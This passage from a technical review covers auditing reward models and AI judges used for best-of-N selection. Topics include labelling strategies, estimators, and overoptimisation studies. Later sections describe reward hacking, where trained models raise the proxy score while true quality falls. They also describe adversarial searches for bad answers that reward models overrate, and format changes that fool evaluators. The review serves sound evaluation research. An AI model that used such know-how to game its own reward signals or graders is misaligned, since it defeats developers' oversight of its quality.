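Ties for the highest score can make a judge's measured accuracy depend on the scoring program. Suppose a judge gives the same score to one correct answer and three wrong ones. Breaking the tie at random gives the judge an expected accuracy of 25%. A program that requires the correct answer to score strictly higher gives it 0%, and one that accepts equal scores gives it 100%. A program that returns the first of the tied answers also gives it 100% if the test set always lists the correct one first.

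To match selection that breaks ties at random, we can split the remaining places equally among the tied candidates. For example, if three candidates tie for the last two places in a top-k selection, each counts as two-thirds selected. This matters a great deal for judges that often give tied scores, such as GPT-5 in Landesberg's main experiment.

Pooling answers across prompts can inflate top-k precision, just as it can inflate a correlation. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each of 100 prompts. All the answers to ten easy prompts are correct, and each of the other 90 prompts has one correct answer. An evaluator that scores every answer to an easy prompt above every answer to a hard one, but scores answers to the same prompt at random, has a top-100 precision of 100% across all 1,000 answers. It picks a correct answer only 10% of the time in best-of-10 on the hard prompts, the same as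 a random pick.

There are also two ways to average recovery over prompts. Suppose the evaluator achieves 0.36 of an available gain of 0.40 on one prompt, and loses 0.01 on another where the available gain is 0.01. The two recoveries are 90% and −100%, which average to −5%. Dividing the total gain by the total available gain gives 85%. Landesberg uses the second method, which keeps prompts with almost no available gain from dominating the result. It also works when some prompts have answers that are all equally good, for which recovery on its own is undefined.

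### Good candidates with low scores

Precision covers only the candidates that the evaluator selects. B's top 100 are all good, but the pool contains 500 good candidates, so B's recall is 20%. B orders the other 400 no better than chance. The low recall hardly affects best-of-64, because the draw almost always includes at least one of the top 100. It is a problem for a developer who wants 500 good answers for training, or whose model rarely produces the kind of answer that B recognises.

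An evaluator may also consistently reject one kind of good answer. If a mathematics judge gives low scores to correct but unusual proofs, the answers it selects could still all be correct, which would make top-k precision perfect. A model trained on those answers would have fewer unusual proofs to learn from. Regret and recovery count a rejected answer if it was better than the one selected, but they require labels for the whole pool. When all the correct answers are equally good, both measures are the same whichever one the evaluator picks. Measuring recall separately for each kind of answer would reveal the problem.

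### Reward-model benchmarks

Newer reward-model benchmarks use larger sets of answers instead of pairs, which is closer to best-of-N.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has the largest sets of answers of the three benchmarks here. Four language models answered questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, and the tests' own checking programs marked the answers right or wrong. The collection has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. Each set of 32 answers to a prompt comes from one model, so the mistakes in it are ones that the model makes naturally. On the coding questions, the curves of many reward models fell as the number of answers increased.

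Frick and colleagues discarded prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, to try to exclude lucky guesses and very easy prompts. They made exceptions for tests with few answer options. But prompts with rare correct answers are often where best-of-N can improve results most, and where an evaluator has the most wrong answers to overrate, so PPE's results may not carry over to them.

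Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, built lists of one winning answer and at least two losing ones, drawn from the responses of 14 language models to real users' prompts. GPT-4 supplied the quality scores, and its preferences matched human annotators' on 75% of sampled pairs for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. A reward model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser:

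best-of-N accuracy = (lists with the winner above all losers) / (all lists).

Picking the winner from a list is much harder than judging pairs, and it can separate models with similar pairwise accuracy. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral-8x7B had pairwise accuracies of 66% and 67%, but best-of-N accuracies of 30% and 49%. Chance accuracy depends on the number of losers in the list and how the model judges them. With two losers, a model that assigns random scores passes a third of the time. A model that guesses each comparison separately passes a quarter of the time, because it must guess right twice.

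*RewardBench 2* uses one correct answer and three wrong ones for most of its roughly 1,900 prompts, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% for pairs. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs. A separate group of 102 prompts has several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also earns credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

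Many of the wrong answers in *RewardBench 2* are deliberate. To test factual accuracy, for instance, it includes answers from some models that were instructed to add subtle errors. An evaluator that catches these errors may still overrate answers that a model gets wrong while trying to be correct.

Four answers are also too few to expose a rare defect. If the correct answer came from the better half of our pool of 1,000 and the three wrong ones from the worse half, A would score 94% and B 40%. With 32 random draws per prompt, as in PPE, A's success rate would peak at 93% with six answers and fall to 72% with all 32, while B's would reach 98%.

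## Collecting ground truth for highly scored candidates

To find out how good a new system's highest-scored outputs are, the developer has to label some of the system's own outputs, because a public benchmark contains other models' answers. Generating and scoring candidates takes only computation, but labeling one may take an expert's time, so the developer has to choose carefully which to label.

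### The cost of labelling at random

Estimating a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

independent labels. For a precision of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, that is 246. But if the developer wants the precision of the top 1% of scores and labels candidates at random, only one label in 100 falls in that slice, so the total rises to about 24,600. At ten minutes per label, the difference is between 41 hours of work and 4,100.

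Labelling only the top 1% of candidates saves expert work. The developer still has to generate and score about 24,600 candidates to find 246 in that group, but the experts label only those 246.

### An audit with 500 labels

Labelling only the highest-scored candidates leaves no baseline to compare them with, so it is better to label mostly high-scored candidates and a few others.

1. The system writes 100 answers to each prompt, with the same model, settings and filters as in real use.
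2. The evaluator scores all 50,000 answers, and the developer ranks the answers to each prompt, breaking ties at random.
3. The developer chooses one answer per prompt to label. For 250 randomly chosen prompts, it is the top answer. For another 150, it is a random answer from ranks 2 to 10, and for the last 100, a random answer from ranks 11 to 100.
4. Experts label the 500 answers in random order, without seeing the scores.
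5. The developer weights each label by the number of answers it represents and calculates intervals.

The answers must come from the system itself because an evaluator's errors depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Whether or Where?*, one reward model's top-scored answers to coding problems were 13 percentage points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and 13 points worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

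The audit might give these results:

| Rank within prompt | Answers | Labels | Correct | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 250 | 60% | 2 |
| 2–10 | 4,500 | 150 | 80% | 30 |
| 11–100 | 45,000 | 100 | 40% | 450 |

The top answers are 20 ± 9 points worse than the next nine, so this evaluator is flawed at the top of its ranking. If the 500 labels had been spread evenly, about five would have gone to top answers, and the margin of error on their precision would have been 43 points instead of 6.

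Of the 500 labelled answers, 62% are correct, but this overestimates accuracy across the whole pool because the sample contains a disproportionate share of good answers. Weighting the answers to correct for this gives an estimate of 43.8%. Its margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 4 for an even sample, so the developer has given up some precision about the average to learn more about the highly scored answers.

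The same labels can estimate the result of best-of-N. If πᵢ is the chance that candidate i receives a label, the estimator is

V̂(N) = (1/P) · Σ wᵢ(N) · qᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled candidates, P is the number of prompts, qᵢ is the candidate's quality and wᵢ(N) is its chance of winning best-of-N within its own prompt's pool. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Dividing by πᵢ makes up for the candidates that went unlabelled, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every candidate that could win has some chance of a label. Setting N = 1 gives the pool average.

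### Where to put the labels

If the developer divides candidates into groups (strata), the most precise plan gives each stratum a share of the labels proportional to W · σ, where W is the stratum's weight in the quantity being estimated and σ is the standard deviation of quality within the stratum. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives very different plans for different quantities. If σ is similar in every stratum, candidates with the top 1% of scores should get about 1% of the labels to estimate the pool average, but 47% to estimate the result of best-of-64.

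Most recent work on active testing, which means choosing what to label so that fewer labels are needed, estimates an average over all items. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a small model answer each test question ten times, group the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning, and divide the labels among the groups using an approximate Neyman rule. This method needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. *Metric Match* (2026) chooses texts for people to label in order to estimate an AI judge's overall agreement with those people. Developers can use these methods to audit the top-scored candidates, but only after changing the target to accuracy on those candidates, because otherwise few of the labels will go to them.

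Stratifying by the evaluator's score is simple and can work well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated taking 60 labels from each tenth of a classifier's score range instead of sampling at random. This reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but that of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036.

Some methods choose labels one at a time, using the earlier labels to decide which candidate to label next. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) credits Farquhar and colleagues with showing that a plain average of such labels is biased and with deriving weights that correct it. With K candidates and M labels in total, the weight of the m-th label is

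1 + [(K − M)/(K − m)] · [1/((K − m + 1) · p_m) − 1],

where p_m was the probability of choosing that candidate at that step. If every remaining candidate was equally likely, the weight is 1.

Weights like these can backfire when an important candidate had a very small chance of being sampled, because its label then dominates the estimate. Liu and colleagues found that weighting individual labels did no better than random sampling on their four benchmarks, so they used strata instead. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, 2026) limit the problem by mixing in a small share of uniform sampling, which keeps every probability above zero. Marsigli (*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, 2026) combines strata with unequal probabilities inside them and proves that, under mild conditions, this is more precise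 than either technique alone, though a very poor choice of probabilities can still limit the gain.

### The whole best-of-N curve from one pool

When labels are cheap, as with software tests, the developer can label all K answers to each prompt. The estimate for one prompt weights q₍ⱼ₎, the quality of the answer ranked j-th from the bottom, by the selection probability given earlier:

V̂(N) = Σ [C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)] · q₍ⱼ₎, for j = N to K.

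This is the exact average over every possible draw, so the developer doesn't need to simulate draws, and it is unbiased for every N up to K. For example, if five answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, are wrong, wrong, correct, correct and wrong, the estimated success rates for N = 1 to 5 are 40%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The developer then averages these curves over all the prompts.

When N = K, the estimate uses only the top answer to each prompt, so labelling the other answers doesn't make it more precise. With one useful label per prompt, a margin of error of 5 percentage points at a success rate of 80% requires 246 prompts.

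The developer can also skip most labels if only large budgets matter. In a pool of 256 answers, the top 16 have 99.1% of the total weight at N = 64. Labelling those 16 leaves less than one percentage point of uncertainty about the pool's success rate at that budget. At N = 16 they have only about two-thirds of the weight, so the developer would also need to label a weighted random sample of the rest.

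### Budgets beyond the pool

The labels determine the curve only up to N = K. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores, for example, has only 3% of its full effect at N = 32, compared with 63% at N = 1,000, so an audit with 32 answers per prompt could easily miss it. A larger pool can still miss a rarer defect, so *Whether or Where?* advises against extrapolating a rising curve. Drawing 1,000 times with replacement from the 32 answers doesn't help, because the best draw is almost always the top answer of the 32.

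To solve this problem, the developer needs candidates with higher scores, which take many ordinary samples to find. More labels at the same pool size won't be enough. Even if n labels from a slice include no failures, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n.

Research on rare failures of language models offers some ways to reach such candidates with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. One of its methods splits a rare event into a series of score levels and multiplies the chances of passing from each level to the next. An event with a probability of one in a million might be split into three steps, each with a 1% chance, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each step. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language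 Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically move computation towards partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the event.

Another approach samples from a modified model that produces the event more often, then reweights the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the modified model rarely produces some kinds of failure, the weights on those failures become extremely large and the estimate may become unreliable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the highest failure probability among untested queries.

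All four papers estimate how often a model produces certain outputs, not how accurate an evaluator is. Their sampling methods could help with an audit if the rare event is a very high evaluator score, which a program can detect without a label. Experts would then label only the candidates that reach that score. Extrapolation is harder to justify because it assumes that the tail continues smoothly, and a defect at the highest scores would break that assumption.

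### Prompts as the unit of resampling

A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. For best-of-N, the developer should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together. Landesberg did this 1,000 times and got an interval of 18.9% to 23.3% around the main experiment's recovery of 21.0%.

Resampling individual answers would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. If c is the correlation between the qualities of two answers to the same prompt, labelling m answers per prompt multiplies the variance of the estimated average by 1 + (m − 1)c, compared with labelling the same number of independent answers. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so c is about 0.81. With four answers per prompt,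 the factor is 3.4, and 20,000 answers give about as much information on average quality as 5,800 independent ones. The 500-label audit therefore took only one answer from each prompt.

Resampling answers would also distort the selection, because about 37% of the resampled pools would be missing their top answer and others would contain several copies of it.

### Separate data for finding and confirming a defect

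Audits often cover many tasks, models or budgets, and the worst result will look worse than it really is. Suppose a developer checks 20 tasks with 100 labels each, and the true precision is 80% on all of them. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 72.5% on average. If the developer uses the same labels to confirm the problem, they will find a 7.5-point drop that isn't real. The peak of a noisy best-of-N curve is too high for the same reason.

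To avoid this, the developer can use cross-fitting. They split the prompts into two halves, use one to decide whether there is a problem and choose a remedy, such as a limit on N, and use the other to measure how much the remedy helps. The developer then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two results. This uses every label for both tasks without testing any choice on the labels used to make it.

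*Whether or Where?* used it on pools of 32 answers per prompt. If the four highest-scored answers in one half were worse than average, the paper used that half to choose the best limit on N from eight options between 1 and 32. It then used the other half to compare this limit with N = 32. Otherwise, it kept N at 32.

The split has to be between prompts, because answers to the same prompt would bring the same chance effects into both halves. If the two halves lead to different limits, the averaged gain measures the procedure for choosing a limit rather than any one limit, and the developer needs fresh prompts to test the final choice. The developer also needs fresh prompts after changing the evaluator in response to the test labels.

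### Scarce and disputed excellence

The calculations so far assume that labels are reliable and that the system produces enough good candidates to study. Both assumptions are weakest among the best candidates. Zhang and colleagues point out that excellent answers are rare in a model's own output, so finding them by sampling is very inefficient. A stronger model could supply them instead, but its answers may differ from the system's own in style as well as quality.

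Their experiment with medical questions shows the risk. They trained three reward models on preferences from GPT-4.1, then used each one to train the same language model. They evaluated the trained models by win rate, judged by GPT-4.1, and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written grading criteria.

| Answers used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
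| The model's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Gemini's answers made the reward model worse when used alone. Adding them to the model's own answers raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to an AI judge. The experiment trained a reward model, but an evaluator could similarly score well in an audit based on a stronger model's answers by recognising that model's style. Such answers can test whether an evaluator recognises excellence, but they shouldn't be included in an estimate of how well selection will work.

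Experts also disagree more when candidates are close in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories by frontier models, and two annotators agreed barely more often than the chance rate of 50%. The same annotators were unanimous, seven to none, on pairs with a clear difference in quality. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to taste, because some annotators cared most about engagement and authenticity while others weighed many qualities.

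If there is a right answer and experts disagree only because of noise, more labels can overcome the noise, but it takes many of them. Two experts who each err independently 40% of the time agree on 52% of pairs. Errors at that rate shrink any real difference to a fifth of its size, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many labels as it would without errors. If experts disagree because their tastes differ, extra labels will show what the average expert prefers, but there may be no single ground truth for the evaluator to match. The developer can measure agreement in the top slice by labelling some of its candidates twice, since agreement across the whole pool would be too optimistic an estimate.

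### AI judges as a source of labels

Labels from an AI judge cost less than labels from experts, but the judge's errors become part of the ground truth. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if a judge's right-or-wrong labels match the truth at a rate *a*, the judge can misstate a system's success rate by up to 1 − *a*. A judge with 84% agreement could be off by 16 percentage points.

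A small set of expert labels can correct this bias:

estimate = average judge label on many candidates + average of (expert label − judge label) on the candidates with both.

The second term estimates the judge's bias, so the result is unbiased however poor the judge is. If r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts' labels, the best version of this estimator is at most as precise as using 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator can do better with the same information. They also prove that r² is at most ½ when the judge's agreement rate with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true success rate. In that case, the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most half, even if it labels an unlimited number of candidates.

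We can derive this limit and tighten it slightly. The quantity 1 − r² is the share of variance in the true labels that remains once we know the judge's labels. If a candidate is correct with probability p given the judge's label, the remaining variance is p(1 − p). This is at least half of the smaller of p and 1 − p, because the larger is at least ½. The average of the smaller value over all candidates is the error rate of the best guess we could make from the judge's label. When a is no higher than b, we can't do better than guess "correct" every time, which is wrong at a rate of 1 − b. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by the total variance, b(1 − b), gives 1 − r² ≥ 1/(2b), so the judge can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most 2b. For a precision of 0.8, the factor is at most 1.6, so the number of expert labels needed can fall from 246 to no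 lower than 154.

A judge that has high agreement with the ground truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. If 80% of the answers are correct, a judge that calls every answer correct has 80% agreement but doesn't reduce that number at all.

This limit is more likely to apply among highly scored candidates. Suppose a system is right 40% of the time across the whole pool but 90% of the time among its highest-scored candidates, and a judge has 85% agreement in both groups. The limit applies only among the highest-scored candidates, where the judge's agreement is below the system's success rate.

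In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, using a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped a little. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Labeling some kinds of items at a higher rate than others may also help, because the proof assumes random sampling. However, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge rarely saved more than half of the labels within a stratified sample.

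Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine both ideas by using easily obtained predictions for every item to reduce the variance and to decide which items to label. In tests on tabular data and images, their method needed fewer labels than earlier methods. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that collects an expensive rating only where the rating is likely to improve the estimate enough to justify its cost.

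Agreement between several AI judges isn't a substitute for expert labels, because the judges may share the same errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, but each model's agreement with a team of professionals was only 0.21. The professionals' agreement with a non-expert annotator was no better, at 0.17, so the human labels were a weak standard. Even so, the models' agreement with each other was no evidence that they were right. The risk is greatest when the evaluator under audit is a language model, because selection favours the candidates it overrates, and a similar judge may overrate the same ones.

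## Testing the evaluator on outputs optimised against it

An audit uses labelled answers from the starting model. A larger selection budget brings in rarer answers, and training can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write. An evaluator can pass the audit and still overrate these answers, so developers also need to test it on outputs that selection, training or deliberate search has pushed towards high scores.

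Training can move a model very far from its starting point. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained some language models until their KL divergence from the starting model passed 150 nats. Best-of-N would need more than 10⁶⁵ candidates to move that far, by the usual formula. KL is a poor way to compare the two methods, and much of that movement may not have affected quality, but no pool of ordinary samples can replace such a model's outputs in a test of the evaluator.

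Evaluators with similar accuracy on ordinary answers can disagree about optimised ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same summarisation data, starting from five language models that differed only in the random seed for pretraining, the initial training on general text. The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings agreed even less on answers from a model trained against one of them.

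### Selecting from larger pools

The simplest test needs a starting model, the evaluator, a set of prompts and a gold evaluator. The developer samples thousands of answers to each prompt and scores them all with both evaluators. The developer then takes the answer that the evaluator being tested scores highest out of N, and plots its average score from each evaluator as N grows. This is the same best-of-N curve as before, but with gold scores in place of expert labels. A falling gold score indicates overoptimisation.

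Most later studies copy the design of Gao and colleagues, who had a language model write pairs of answers. The gold evaluator then labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The reward models being tested were trained on 90% of these labels. The gold score is the ground truth by definition, so any gap between it and a reward model's score is the reward model's error.

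The gold score of the best-of-N pick closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain over the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The whole gain has disappeared at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence.

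The decline can be hard to notice because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 3 nats, or N = 54, then under the formula the gain is still 84% of its peak at N = 1,000 and reaches zero only at about N = 442,000. A developer who stopped testing at N = 1,000 might mistake the early decline for noise.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000. Quality therefore changed smoothly with selection pressure in their experiments. This is encouraging for extrapolation, but another evaluator could still have a rarer defect.

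The constants α and β changed smoothly with the reward model's number of parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a given size. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Gao and colleagues did not find as simple a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of size.

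Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator learns from M comparisons. These comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the evaluator knows nothing about any others. The best it can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. The expected gain is therefore at most

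σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the budget limits the gain. Beyond that, only more data can raise the limit.

Real reward models learn about answers outside their training data, so the experiments matter more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator. They then selected from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, R² was still about 0.95. For the smallest reward model, a formula with log M instead of √(log M) fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain.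 Either way, returns on extra data diminish quickly, since √(log M) rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

Selecting from larger pools takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues report that it took about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which covers 8.4 nats. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers. The test also misses errors that the evaluator makes only on answers the starting model is too unlikely to write.

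### Training a model against the evaluator

To reach those answers, the developer can train a model against the evaluator with the same method and settings as in real use. They save copies of the model at regular intervals (checkpoints) and have experts or a gold evaluator rate each checkpoint's answers to prompts that were not in training. The results show how true quality changes during training, when it peaks, and how much of the gain is then lost.

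For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero. In these fits, α was nearly the same for all reward models, and only β changed with their size.

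Training against a reward model reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N. It also began with a larger gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score, so the evaluator's score had to rise further to produce the same improvement in the gold score. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

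Later experiments show why a developer should report more than one checkpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that AI judges would favour. Every ten training steps, a larger judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, rated the stories as the gold evaluator. The ratings are in Elo points, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

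A model trained against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict peaked at 803 points, then fell to 501 by step 460, the last checkpoint. A model trained against an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a lower peak but scored 542 at step 460. Which judge looks better therefore depends on whether the models are compared at their peaks or at the last checkpoint. A developer who can measure quality reliably during training could stop near the peak, but one who can't should care more about how far quality falls afterwards.

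The size of the trained model also affects when a decline appears. Against the same reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 130, a 4-billion-parameter model at about step 320, and the two smaller models near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues found peaks at similar KL divergences for different sizes, so the larger models may have reached the same divergence in fewer steps. Either way, a short trial with a small model could end before the decline begins.

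A training run without a decline is weak evidence that other runs will have none, because another random seed or learning rate may lead the model to different errors. Training also takes a lot of compute. In the experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, with four more machines running the judge.

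### Ensembles under the same tests

Coste and colleagues tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one, using both selection and training. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was the gold evaluator. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

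Best-of-N showed no overoptimisation up to N = 12,500 when it used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It did show overoptimisation when it used the mean and the labels were noisy, because one score that is far too high can still raise the average. All three methods beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in training. Without a KL penalty, taking the lowest of the reward models' scores or penalising disagreement between them reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

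Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks and also examined the outputs. Ensembles still beat single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining, but all the members shared some errors. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat models overused formulaic layouts.

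*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with real ground truth. A model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with the combined judgement of several evaluators as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains the limit by splitting each evaluator's error into a part common to all members and a part specific to one. If the specific parts are independent, the variance of the error in an average of m evaluators is

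σ_c² + σ_e²/m,

where σ_c² is the variance of the common part and σ_e² is that of each specific part. Adding members shrinks only the second term. Disagreement comes only from the specific parts too, so a penalty for disagreement does nothing about an error that every member makes.

### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Ordinary training optimises only for a high score, which good answers can also get, so it may never find an evaluator's worst errors. A more demanding test is to search specifically for bad answers that score well. This search needs a measure of quality to guide it and an independent one to confirm the results.

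*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to search for answers that the target reward model scored above its average for the prompt and a second reward model scored very low. Disagreement between two reward models was a good sign of poor quality only for unusual answers. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on those from the search.

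They used two criteria for success. The standard criterion is met when the target reward model scores the found answer higher than another answer that is truly better. The strict criterion requires the found answer to have a reward model score above the average for ordinary answers and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. They describe this gold score cutoff as the bottom 5%, but for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.

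On 128 test prompts with a gold reward model, the search made four attempts per prompt, of which one was used, and met both criteria on every prompt. Replacing words with synonyms met the standard criterion on 19% of prompts and the strict one on none. Ordinary training, continued for three times as long as was best for quality, met the strict criterion on only 1.3%. Most of its answers were good apart from minor quirks.

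Bukharin and colleagues also searched for errors in three leading reward models and asked people and two AI judges to confirm them by the standard criterion:

| Target reward model | Confirmed by people | Confirmed by DeepSeek-R1 | Confirmed by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

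Each reward model had different weaknesses, and answers found for one rarely worked on another. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each new evaluator, including a retrained one. When Bukharin and colleagues added the found answers to the training data, the search stopped succeeding after two rounds, but a different search might still find errors. A search guided by a second reward model will also miss bad answers that both models overrate.

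### Changing the input without changing the ranking

Another test requires no new labels. The developer takes labelled pairs and changes their wording or layout in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, so the original labels still apply. The developer then measures how much the evaluator's pairwise accuracy falls.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces and renamed variables in code. The accuracy of ten leading reward models fell sharply under all kinds of change, sometimes to below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct answer gave its result in one format and every incorrect answer in another. Swapping the formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising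 the format.

The changes also affected which reward model ranked first. Of the seven that output a numerical score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. This test could therefore help a developer choose between evaluators with similar benchmark accuracy.

The paraphrase test has two main weaknesses. Automatic paraphrasing can alter the meaning, in which case a changed score may be correct. An evaluator can also be perfectly consistent but wrong, for example if it overrates long answers however they are worded. In addition, the test uses ordinary benchmark pairs. A developer could make it more relevant to selection by paraphrasing the top-scored candidates and counting how often a different one wins best-of-N.

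Changes to an evaluator's input can also shift the best selection budget. When *Whether or Where?* removed the question from the Tulu reward model's input, best-of-N accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64. The obvious explanation is that the reward model needed the question to recognise a correct answer. To test this, the paper scored the same answers with two more versions of the input. One hid the question's content but kept its place in the conversation, and the other shuffled the questions.

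| Input to the Tulu reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Top 1% of scores, compared with the pool | Best N | Drop from best N to N = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Hidden question | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Shuffled question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

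Hiding the question removed the same information as leaving it out but caused no clear decline, so missing content alone can't explain the failure. The answer-only version also changed the layout of the conversation, which the paper treats as an important alternative explanation. Other results fit this explanation. Without the question, the same reward model showed no clear decline on the easier GSM8K problems, and a Skywork reward model kept improving up to N = 256 on MATH-500.

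The move from 64 to 4 is less precise than it appears, because accuracy hardly changed between N = 64 and N = 256 when the evaluator was given the question. The decline when it was given only the answers is well supported. Before attributing such a decline to the evaluator, a developer should check that the test used the same input format as the real system, and change only one part of the input at a time.

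### From a found failure to its importance

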